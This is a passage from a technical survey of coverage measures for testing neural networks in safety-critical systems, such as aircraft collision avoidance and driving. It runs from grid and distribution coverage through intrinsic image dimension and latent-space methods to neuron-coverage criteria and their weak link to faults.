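It doesn't quite hold for those either. Suppose the own aircraft is 50 feet below a level intruder and descending at 120 feet per minute, ten seconds before their closest approach. The second constraint removes this encounter because the own aircraft is moving away vertically. But the vertical gap will have grown to only 70 feet by then, which is still a near collision if the aircraft are also close horizontally.

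The altitude limit allows for the own aircraft changing its vertical rate, while the rule that removes aircraft moving apart assumes that the rate stays the same. An aircraft 200 feet below the intruder and descending gently is safe unless its pilot is told to climb, which is the kind of instruction VerticalCAS gives. Tests that leave out all such encounters can't detect wrong advice from the network there. The published totals imply that the rule about aircraft moving apart removes half the grid, or 96,000 combinations, and that the altitude limit removes only another 19,584.

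Merging the nine previous advisories into one bin causes a different problem, because VerticalCAS has a separate network for each one. A single data point in the merged bin tests one network and leaves eight untested. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) explains that the previous advisory also determines which advisories the system may give next. Julian and Kochenderfer found that if pilots reacted up to three seconds late, near collisions became possible in their model because the system kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Preventing repeated reversals ruled out these near collisions.

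VerticalCAS itself may not need such a drastic reduction. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, checks each of nine VerticalCAS networks at all 4,053,465 points of its grid, about 36.5 million checks in total. These networks do take the intruder's vertical rate as an input. The best designs agree with the original table on at least 97% of the points, and a small additional table stores the right answers for the rest. Checking every point is feasible because small networks take little compute to run and the original table supplies the right answers. Reducing the grid is more useful when every combination needs its own simulated flight.

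### Are the proportions right?

The study of combinations does not cover how often each one should occur. The same group's follow-up, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026), addresses representativeness for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right.

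The method takes one variable at a time. Engineers first choose a target distribution, preferably from real flights, otherwise from reference simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement. Here the researchers relied on expert judgement. They then divide the variable into bins and require every bin to contain at least one data point. If it does, they compare the share of data in each bin, Q, with the target share, P, using two measures:

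Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ P log(P/Q)

Cramér's V = √(Σ (Q − P)²/P)

Both measures are zero if the data match the target exactly. The first is especially sensitive to bins that should contain data according to the target but have hardly any. Stefani and colleagues also tried the better-known chi-squared test, which European guidance mentions. The test rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly, because with that much data even tiny deviations are statistically significant.

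| System and variable | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| VerticalCAS: own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| VerticalCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HorizontalCAS: distance to intruder | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
| HorizontalCAS: bearing of intruder | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
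| HorizontalCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| HorizontalCAS: intruder's speed | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| HorizontalCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

A result counts as good or better if the divergence is below 0.15 and Cramér's V is below 0.20. Four of the eight variables meet both thresholds. Relative altitude shows why filling bins isn't enough. Nearly 90% of its bins contain data, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target spreads them across 2,800 feet in each direction. The target itself may be wrong, since Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters also tend to occur at small relative altitudes.

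The reported values of Cramér's V seem to be about ten times too small. When the data are close to the target, the divergence is approximately V²/2. For the distance to the intruder, a divergence of 0.0236 therefore implies a V of about 0.22, but the paper reports 0.0212. The time to closest approach in HorizontalCAS shows the same discrepancy. Dividing the sum by an extra factor of 99, the number of bins minus one, would explain both. If so, the relative altitude has a V of about 1.7 instead of a "good" 0.17 and fails on both measures, and the distance to the intruder no longer passes.

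The follow-up measures coverage for each variable separately, not for combinations of variables, where the earlier study found much lower coverage. In the follow-up, the three VerticalCAS variables have 90%, 64% and 100% of their bins filled. In the earlier study, a dataset of the same size covered 3.36% of the combinations. The two studies use different ranges for the same system, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from counting combinations.

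### Shapes and densities

Some measures of coverage don't use bins. Stefani and colleagues summarise a 2024 comparison of such measures by Hirschle and colleagues. One is the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data points. For the braking network with one input, the distance to the car ahead, the hull is the interval between the smallest and largest distances in the data. Ten examples at 5, 15 and so on up to 95 metres cover 90% of the range from 0 to 100 metres, but so do two examples at 5 and 95 metres, because the hull ignores gaps inside it. The hull also becomes hard to compute when there are many variables.

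Another measure draws a sphere around each data point and adds up the space that the spheres cover. The result depends heavily on the radius. With a radius of 1 metre, the spheres around the ten braking examples cover 20% of the range, and with 5 metres they cover all of it. With 10 metres, they extend from −5 to 105 metres, which is 110% of the range.

Hirschle and colleagues favour *kernel density estimation*, which places a smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps together. Regions where the total is low are thinly covered. They found that this method worked better with many variables and could show where data were missing. But an engineer still has to choose how wide to make the bumps and how low a density counts as a gap. Bins also involve arbitrary choices, but they produce a definite list of missing combinations that a simulator can work through.

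### Is the list of conditions good enough?

All of these measures take the list of conditions or variables as given. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) also proposes a way to check the list. The paper divides recorded driving into scenarios, such as another car cutting in. Type I coverage measures how much of the ODD the scenarios cover. Type II coverage measures how much of the recorded driving fits any of the scenario categories. A low Type II score can mean that a category is missing from the list.

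For Type I, they attach tags to each scenario, such as "truck" or "actor at left", and count how often each tag occurs in each category. If L is the set of tags, C the set of categories and N the count for one tag in one category, then

coverage(n) = (1 / (n × |L| × |C|)) × Σ min(n, N)

The sum runs over every tag in every category. The engineer chooses n, the number of examples each tag should have. Examples of a tag beyond the first n add nothing to the sum, so a million ordinary lane-keeping scenarios can't make up for a lack of cut-in scenarios.

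De Gelder and colleagues tested the measures on drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways, using ten categories and 18 tags. Type I coverage was 100% for n = 10 but lower for n = 100, because some events are rare. For example, the recordings contained only 13 scenarios in which a car merged into an occupied lane while another vehicle nearby moved to the left. Some combinations may be impossible, or so rare that a score of 100% is neither achievable nor necessary.

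The simplest Type II measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the other 25%, no vehicle was performing any of the listed activities, or there was no other vehicle. Adding a sensible category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised the score to 100%, but uninformative categories can also raise it. De Gelder and colleagues point out that "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would together cover every moment while describing almost nothing. Wrongly detected scenarios also raise the score.

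Type II coverage can't reveal a condition that never occurred in the recordings. Full Type I coverage becomes harder as categories are added, because each new category needs its own examples. De Gelder and colleagues use "completeness" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that the data has no missing values. A dataset with high coverage can still be incomplete in this sense, for example if the sensors failed to record a car's path.

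### What is one data point in a bin worth?

The main objection to counting bins is that a network can be wrong elsewhere in a bin that contains a data point, as the braking example showed. In the VerticalCAS grid, a bin spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second.

Stefani and colleagues accept that a covered bin shows only that a test has reached the region, not that the network behaves correctly there, so coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They compare coverage with an older model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, this corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first requirement. They suggest deliberately introducing faults to check whether the tests in a region detect them.

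Their reply is reasonable, but "necessary" is too strong if it refers to the network's behaviour. The braking network trained on examples at 29 and 31 metres was correct everywhere even though eight of its ten bins were empty. Coverage is necessary for a claim that rests on testing alone, because a region without tests has no results to support the claim. A low score is therefore more informative to engineers than a high one, since it shows where they lack test results.

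A high coverage score might still be a useful sign if networks generally did better in well-covered situations. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in *What Did I Learn?*. They trained a network to plan a car's path on driving data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. For each Boston scene, they counted how often the same combination of features, such as an intersection with a vehicle ahead, had occurred in the training data, and combined this count with an estimate of the scene's complexity. Scenes with higher combined scores tended to have smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so the score accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in the errors. Because the score mixes coverage with complexity, the effect of coverage alone remains unclear. Braat and colleagues suggest that their list of nine features may leave out things that matter. About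 2% of the Boston scenes matched none of the features, including one in which the car appeared to be in a car park.

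## Why is coverage so hard for images and other large inputs?

A test result applies to one input. To conclude anything about nearby inputs, engineers have to assume a limit on how fast the network's output and the right answer can change. Under that assumption, passing a dense enough set of tests would guarantee small errors everywhere, but the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of values in the input.

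### What full coverage would guarantee

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x and T(x) the right answer, both of them numbers. Suppose that f changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, and T by at most L. Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz condition*. Suppose also that every feasible input lies within a distance r of some tested sample, and that the network's error on each sample is at most e. For any feasible input x and its nearest sample s,

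|f(x) − T(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(s)| + |f(s) − T(s)| + |T(s) − T(x)| ≤ Kr + e + Lr

The error is therefore at most e + (K + L)r on every feasible input, tested or not. For example, suppose a network estimates a car's stopping distance from its speed. The true distance grows by at most 1 metre per km/h, and the network's estimate changes by at most 2 metres per km/h. If the engineers test every whole km/h, r is 0.5 km/h. If the error on those tests is at most 0.5 metres, the error at any speed is at most 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 metres.

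A classifier, which gives each class a score and returns the class with the highest one, needs a slightly different version. The *margin* m at a sample is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If each score changes by at most K per unit of distance, moving a distance r can lower the correct class's score by up to Kr and raise another class's score by up to Kr. The classifier's answer therefore stays the same if m is greater than 2Kr. For that answer to remain correct, the right answer must also stay the same within r of the sample, which engineers have to establish separately.

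The braking network that switched at 26 metres failed the margin condition. Its ten examples were 10 metres apart, so each answer had to hold for 5 metres in both directions, but the answer at 25 metres changed after only one metre.

Engineers can calculate an upper limit for K from the network's parameters, although for large networks it is often far too high to be useful. L is a property of the world, so they have to find it some other way. They can derive it from physics for stopping distances, but nobody has a formula for the right answer for a photograph. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

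### The number of samples

Suppose each of d input values runs from 0 to 1, and every input must lie within 0.1 of a sample in each value. One sample then covers an interval of length 0.2 in each dimension, so five evenly spaced values per dimension are enough, and the grid has 5^d samples. No other arrangement can use fewer, because each sample covers at most 0.2^d of the total volume.

| Input | Dimensions | Samples needed |
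|---|---|---|
| Two sensor readings | 2 | 25 |
| Ten sensor readings | 10 | 9,765,625 |
| Grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels | 1,024 | about 10^716 |
| One second of sound at 16,000 readings a second | 16,000 | about 10^11,184 |

A looser requirement barely helps. If every pixel may differ by 0.25, two values per pixel are enough, but that still makes 2^1,024 images, or about 10^308. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

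These numbers are for the whole input space, which is almost entirely static. Covering only the feasible images takes fewer samples, but how many fewer depends on how many dimensions those images occupy.

### Distance in many dimensions

A second problem is that distances between inputs become less informative as dimensions are added. The straight-line distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. If both images are 32 by 32 pixels and every brightness value is chosen at random between 0 and 1, each squared difference averages 1/6, so the sum averages about 171 and the distance about 13.1. Large differences at some pixels offset small ones at others, so the standard deviation of the distance is only 0.24. For random points in two dimensions, the standard deviation is almost the same, but the average distance is only 0.52.

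In 1,024 dimensions, nearly all pairs of random points are about equally far apart. Given a million random images, the nearest to a new one would be about 12 away and the farthest about 14. In a square, the farthest of a million random points would typically be more than a thousand times as far away as the nearest. If a coverage measure draws a sphere around each sample, a radius that covers almost nothing is therefore only slightly smaller than one that covers almost everything.

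The problem also occurs with real data, even though photographs are not random points and two frames of the same video can be very close. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between two images by their largest difference at any pixel, and found that the training image nearest to one handwritten 1 was 0.53 away. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey image is at most 0.5 away from every possible image, so it is closer to that handwritten 1 than any training image is.

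As the number of dimensions grows, more of a cube's volume also lies near its surface. The region within 0.05 of the boundary makes up 19% of a unit square, 65% of a ten-dimensional unit cube and 99.997% of a hundred-dimensional one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes from this that a network has to extrapolate when its data have many intrinsic dimensions, even if new inputs come from the same source as the training data.

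### Are new images inside the training data?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, made the same point about the convex hull of the training data. They call a prediction *interpolation* if the new input lies inside the hull and *extrapolation* if it lies outside. They cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point will almost certainly lie outside the hull unless the number of samples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion samples.

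Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they compared more pixel values per image. It also fell as they compared more of the 512 numbers that ResNet-18, an image classifier, uses to represent each picture. With ten of those numbers chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet's test images lay inside the hull, compared with 26% for 20 numbers and 1% for 30. They conclude that current networks almost always extrapolate, and that this does not indicate poor performance, since the networks do very well on images outside the hull.

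Images might form a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Balestriero and colleagues argue that this doesn't make them easier to cover if the surface is curved. A circle, for example, has only one dimension, since a single angle fixes any point on it. But the hull of some points on a circle is a polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside that polygon, however many corners it has.

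Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but straightens out the curve in the data before measuring. He trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. He then trained a second network to compress the 128 values in each classifier's last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features, but only to a limited extent.

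The dispute is partly about which space to use, but the hull is a poor measure of coverage in either one. Even a good dataset scores close to zero in pixel space, while nearly everything scores close to 100% in Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed space. He also found no obvious relationship between the share of test images inside the hull and accuracy. Closeness to individual training examples predicted accuracy better, but he measured closeness in a space the classifier had learned, so this measure can be wrong where the classifier is wrong, as activation patterns can.

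### How many dimensions do natural images have?

The best argument against the enormous numbers above is that real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Moving a camera sideways changes thousands of pixels, but one variable, the distance moved, describes the movement. The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is the number of such variables needed to describe it.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. In d dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^d, so neighbours crowd together at similar distances when d is large. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate for that image is

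d ≈ 1 / (average of log(T_k / T_j) for j = 1 to k − 1)

If k = 2 and the second neighbour is 10% farther away than the first, for example, the estimate is 1/log(1.1), or about 10. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates for many images. They estimated that ImageNet has between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on k, although each image contains 150,528 values.

They checked the method on pictures of dogs made by an image generator. When they let only ten of the generator's input numbers vary, the estimates of intrinsic dimension came out near ten. They also trained classifiers on generated images. Images with more intrinsic dimensions required more training examples for the same accuracy, but enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels across made little difference to the number required. This is good evidence that the d in 5^d should not be the number of pixels.

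Even if images had only 20 dimensions, covering them to within 0.1 in each dimension would take 5^20 samples, or about 95 trillion. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would be enough for only eight dimensions.

Newer methods give much higher estimates. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise. If an image has only a little noise, the model's correction points straight back towards the surface formed by the real images. The number of independent directions among these corrections is the number of dimensions that lead off the surface, and subtracting it from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the surface. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this method finds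 66 dimensions for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and that later work showed that the estimates of Pope and colleagues were far too low.

| Images | Method | Estimated dimensions | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | Neighbour distances | 7 to 13 | 78,125 to 1.2 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | Neighbour distances | 13 to 26 | 1.2 billion to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| ImageNet | Neighbour distances | 26 to 43 | 1.5 × 10^18 to 1.1 × 10^30 |
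| MNIST, digit 1 | Diffusion model | 66 | about 10^46 |
| MNIST, digit 9 | Diffusion model | 152 | about 10^106 |

The higher estimates aren't certain either. The diffusion method has to separate large corrections from negligible ones, and *Losing dimensions* (2024) notes that datasets with many dimensions show no sharp drop between the two. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues prove in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) that their method, which also compares neighbour distances, converges to the true dimension for a wide class of data. But it converges more slowly in higher dimensions, and the true dimension of real datasets is only conjectured. For most real datasets, they tuned the method on dimensions from 10 to 40, so its agreement with the accepted values is weak evidence against a much higher number.

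The sample counts are rough because they treat the surface of real images as a cube with sides of length 1. They also apply only to guarantees based on distance alone. Networks learn to classify photographs well from about a thousand examples per class, so they must use some other regularity in images. If engineers could state that regularity and show that it holds across the operating domain, they might need far fewer samples.

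### Coverage in a latent space

Some researchers use a generative model to find the dimensions, then measure coverage along them. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) uses a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The possible lists form the *latent space*. Training pushes the distribution of each number towards a standard normal, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

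The method works as follows:

1. A filter discards test images that do not resemble the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into a list of numbers. The method ignores any number that hardly varies from image to image.
3. The method discards lists that are too close to the centre of the latent space or too far from it. With many dimensions, nearly all of a normal distribution lies in a thin shell around the centre, another effect of distance in many dimensions.
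4. It divides each dimension into intervals of equal probability.
5. It counts the combinations of intervals that the test images cover, usually three dimensions at a time, and divides by the number of combinations that the shell allows.

Dola and colleagues illustrate this with four images from dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background. The filter rejects one image because it is entirely black. The latent space has five useful dimensions with four intervals each. The other three images cover 11 of these 20 intervals, so coverage is 55%. For larger datasets, the full grid can have around 10^81 cells, so they count combinations of three intervals, each from a different dimension, as engineers do with named conditions such as weather and road surface.

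The coverage score responds to variety. In 585 of 750 comparisons on dSprites, adding images with a previously missing feature raised the score more than adding about nine times as many images without such a feature.

The evidence that coverage also reflects the number of faults found is weaker. Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But they built each test set by adding images to the previous one, so neither number could fall. Two quantities that both keep rising have a rank correlation of 1 even if they are unrelated.

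*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up system, CIT4DNN, that generates tests instead of scoring existing ones. It first computes a list of interval combinations that includes every allowed triple. It then picks a point in the latent space for each entry and decodes it into an image, which gives 100% coverage by construction. Across five datasets, this took about 13,500 to 29,700 images and less than two minutes. Random sampling needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many images to reach 100%.

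The advantage is greater for rare inputs. CIT4DNN can generate images only from an outer shell that contains about one in 10,000 points of the latent distribution. For handwritten digits, it covered this shell with about 16,100 images in 74 seconds, while random sampling produced 1.5 billion images in an hour and covered 88% of it. Two classifiers disagreed on 5% of the ordinary generated digits and 20% of the rare ones, but rarity made no difference on simulated driving images.

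Dola and colleagues count each disagreement between the two networks as a fault, because generated images have no labels. This count misses any image that both networks get wrong in the same way. It may also include images that a person couldn't read, which are probably more common in the outer shell. Dola and colleagues expect images from too far out not to resemble the training data.

### What the generative model leaves out

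A latent space covers only the images that its generative model can produce. For each dataset, Dola and colleagues measured the share of real test images that had at least one generated image close by. It was 90% for pictures of an airport runway and 75% for handwritten digits, but only 27% for the simulated driving images. CIT4DNN reached 100% latent coverage on the driving images too, even though its generator came close to only about a quarter of the real ones.

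The choice of model also changes the score. In the earlier study, Dola and colleagues tried four autoencoders on CIFAR-10. The autoencoders had between 11 and 63 useful dimensions and gave different coverage for the same test images.

A more serious problem is that the autoencoder is usually trained on the same data as the network under test. If the training photographs contain no snow, the autoencoder has nothing from which to learn a latent dimension for snow, and a test set without snow can score 100%. The filter may even discard a snowy photograph added to the test set because it doesn't resemble the training data. *TEASMA* (2023), a paper on judging whether a test set is adequate, points out that the method works only for inputs from the autoencoder's training distribution. A list of named conditions can omit snow too, but an engineer can read the list and notice the omission.

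The filter is meant to keep meaningless images from raising the score. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that existing test generation tools did not check whether their images followed the training distribution. However, the filter checks whether an image resembles the training data, which is not the same as whether it is feasible.

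### No test for feasible inputs

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) defines feasible inputs using a set S of relevant states of the world and an observation process g, such as a camera. The set g(s) contains the inputs that a state s can produce. An input x is feasible if it is in g(s) for at least one s in S.

In one example, a camera looks at an idealised road, and only its sideways position and viewing angle can change. Each image has 1,024 pixels, but these two settings determine all of them, so a grid over the settings can cover every possible image. With five values per setting, the grid would have 25 cells, compared with about 10^716 for a grid with five values per pixel. Each further condition that can vary, such as the light or the position of another car, adds a dimension to the grid.

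This definition makes it easy to produce feasible inputs, since one can choose a state and simulate the camera. Deciding whether a given image is feasible is much harder, because that means searching all the states for one that could have produced it, and nobody can list the states of a real street. Yang and Rinard accept that one generally can't compute or represent the set of feasible inputs directly.

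For aircraft encounters, Stefani and colleagues could use physics to rule out combinations in their grid and report coverage as a share of the rest. No such rule exists for photographs, so a kind of image missing from a dataset may be a dangerous gap or something no camera will ever record. Engineers therefore can't calculate what share of the possible photographs their tests cover. They usually rely on filters based on the training data instead, but the filters' results differ. When Dola and colleagues gave the same 2,000 generated images to three filters, one accepted 1,628, another 1,686 and the third 1,845.

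## Does activating a network's neurons show that it has been tested?

Some testers count how many of a network's neurons their tests activate, much as testers of ordinary software count the lines of code their tests run. They do this because anyone with access to the network can list its neurons, while nobody can list every photograph or sentence it may receive. The count needs no labels or list of conditions, but it is useful only if tests that activate more neurons also find more faults.

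### From lines of code to neurons

*Code coverage* is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. Suppose a braking program has a separate line for wet roads, and it contains the wrong stopping distance. Tests on dry roads never run that line, so they can't reveal the mistake. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, but a gap in coverage means that some rule in the program hasn't been tested.

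In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in their testing system *DeepXplore*, for which they introduced *neuron coverage*. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and the score is the share of neurons covered.

The analogy between activating a neuron and running a line of code is weak, because a programmer writes a line for a purpose, such as handling wet roads, whereas a neuron gets its role from training. A neuron may respond slightly to rain, lorries and shadows, and many other neurons may respond to rain too. So activating it once doesn't test a rule the way running a line of code does.

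Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, describe two assumptions behind code coverage that fail for networks. The first is that inputs which run the same code succeed or fail together, so one can represent the rest. But a network can classify one image correctly and an almost identical one wrongly. The second is that more varied inputs cover more code, but more varied images don't necessarily raise neuron coverage.

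### An example with two neurons

Two neurons are enough to build the braking network that should brake below 30 metres but brakes only below 26. If the distance is d metres, the first neuron computes 26 − d and the second computes d − 26. Each outputs its result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network brakes if the first output is larger than the second.

| Distance | First neuron | Second neuron | Network's answer |
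|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 21 | 0 | brake |
| 15 m | 11 | 0 | brake |
| 55 m | 0 | 29 | do not brake |
| 95 m | 0 | 69 | do not brake |

With a threshold of 0, the tests at 5 and 95 metres activate both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. The network gives the right answer in both tests but fails to brake at 28 metres.

*K-multisection coverage* is stricter. It divides each neuron's output range on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. On the ten training examples from 5 to 95 metres, the first neuron's output ranged from 0 to 21 and the second's from 0 to 69. With k = 3, the first neuron's sections are 7 units wide and the second's are 23. The tests at 5 and 95 metres reach four of the six sections, and adding tests at 15 and 55 metres covers all six. The network answers all four tests correctly, so full coverage still doesn't reveal the fault.

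*Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the training range, with one region above each neuron's maximum and one below its minimum. Tests at 0 and 100 metres, which the network also gets right, produce outputs of 26 and 74, above both maxima. Neither neuron can output less than 0, so boundary coverage can't exceed 50% for this network. *Strong neuron activation coverage*, a variant that counts only the upper regions, would reach 100%.

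### Combinations of neurons

Cheng and colleagues' 2018 proposal included a *k-activation metric*, which treats neurons much as their scenario metric treats pairs of driving conditions. For every group of k neurons in a layer, the tests should produce every combination of active and inactive. A layer of c neurons has C(c, k) such groups, where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of c. Each group has 2^k combinations, so

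number of cells = C(c, k) × 2^k

A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 × 4 = 19,800 cells for pairs and 161,700 × 8 = 1,293,600 for triples. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million cells for pairs and 1.3 billion for triples.

The braking network has one pair of neurons and therefore four cells. The tests at 5 and 95 metres fill two of them. The two neurons can never be active together, so the third cell can't be filled. The fourth requires both to be inactive, which happens only at exactly 26 metres, where the network wrongly fails to brake. A tester who tried to fill that cell would therefore find the fault. This works because both neurons switch at the point where the network changes its answer. In a large network, many neurons switch elsewhere, and a tester usually can't tell which of the empty cells are impossible to fill.

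Other criteria follow modified condition/decision coverage, a rule from avionics software testing. If a program brakes when an obstacle is near and the car is moving, testers must show that each of the two conditions can change the decision on its own. *Sign-sign coverage* treats the neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. It requires two inputs where changing from one to the other switches exactly one neuron in the earlier layer on or off and also switches the neuron in the next layer. The other neurons in the earlier layer can still change their outputs without switching, so this test doesn't isolate a cause as cleanly as the original rule does in code.

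*Surprise coverage* measures how far the neuron outputs for a test input lie from those for the training data. Testers divide the range of distances into intervals and count how many contain at least one test input.

*Neural coverage*, or NLC, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no thresholds or intervals. It measures how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how much each pair of neurons varies together. For a layer of m neurons,

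NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons i and j, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

### Early evidence on faults

Neuron coverage was very easy to achieve. In early experiments, about 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons. A higher activation threshold makes full coverage harder, but then the score depends on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from 2018. The same kind of 5,000-text test set covered 100% of its neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 83% at 0.75.

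Aghababaeyan and colleagues examined whether coverage correlates with the number of faults a test set finds. They first had to define a fault, because a network has no faulty line of code and many of its errors may have the same cause. They described each misclassified image by its true and predicted labels and by features from VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They then grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, which gave 187 faults for one network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

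To check the groups, they retrained that network on 85% of the images in one group and tested it on the rest, and repeated this for the ten largest groups. On average, the retrained network classified 67% of the remaining images in the group correctly, but only 28% of the images in other groups. This suggests that errors in the same group often have a common cause, though the groups are not fully separate.

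They then drew 60 random test sets of each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each set, they counted the faults and calculated several coverage scores, along with a measure called *geometric diversity*:

G = det(V Vᵀ)

Each row of V contains the VGG-16 features of one image. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape these rows span, so it is large for varied images and close to zero for nearly identical ones. For example, two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1, while two with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a diversity of 0.01.

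For four networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and faults was between 0.25 and 0.39. The correlation between neuron coverage and faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and was statistically significant in only two of 20 comparisons. Most correlations for the other coverage criteria weren't significant either. One exception was for a count of the neurons that ranked among the most active in their layer, where the correlation reached 0.36 in one comparison.

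Diversity did better than coverage, but even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranks. The result also depends on how one counts faults. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. The fault groups and the diversity score also both use VGG-16 features, so varied images might fall into more groups for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by grouping all the test images, including the correctly classified ones. The number of these groups in a test set had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults, which makes this explanation less likely.

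### Is NLC a coverage criterion?

NLC outperformed older criteria in its creators' experiments. In their January 2026 review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. A coverage score should never fall when a tester adds tests, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum so that the tester can decide when to stop.

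NLC can fall when tests are added. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 at a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests at ±5 come first, they raise the variance from 0 to 25, and the tests at ±10 then raise it to 62.5. In the opposite order, the score reaches 100 and the tests at ±5 are ignored.

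The effect also occurs in real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers. The lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the score mostly reflects that layer even though it should represent all of them.

Two of the review's authors had earlier helped create surprise coverage, a competing measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic showing that testers can't use NLC to decide when to stop. The older criteria have all three properties the review requires, yet a few dozen inputs can be enough to maximize neuron coverage. Geometric diversity fails the same requirements, since adding a duplicate image reduces it to zero, but it tracked faults better than neuron coverage did. Being a proper coverage criterion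 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a measure to be a good guide to faults.

### Errors and harmless changes in language models

Most of this research concerned image classifiers, but Ren and colleagues studied *transformers*, the kind of network behind almost all current language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one with small changes that did not change the model's answer and one with similar changes that caused an error. In a task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer.

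Earlier studies had often taken a rise in coverage after adding such errors as a sign that a criterion detects them. Ren and colleagues compared this rise with the one from the harmless changes. For models of the same type as GPT-2 and Llama, the rises in percentage points were:

| Criterion | Harmless changes | Changes that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
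| K-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |

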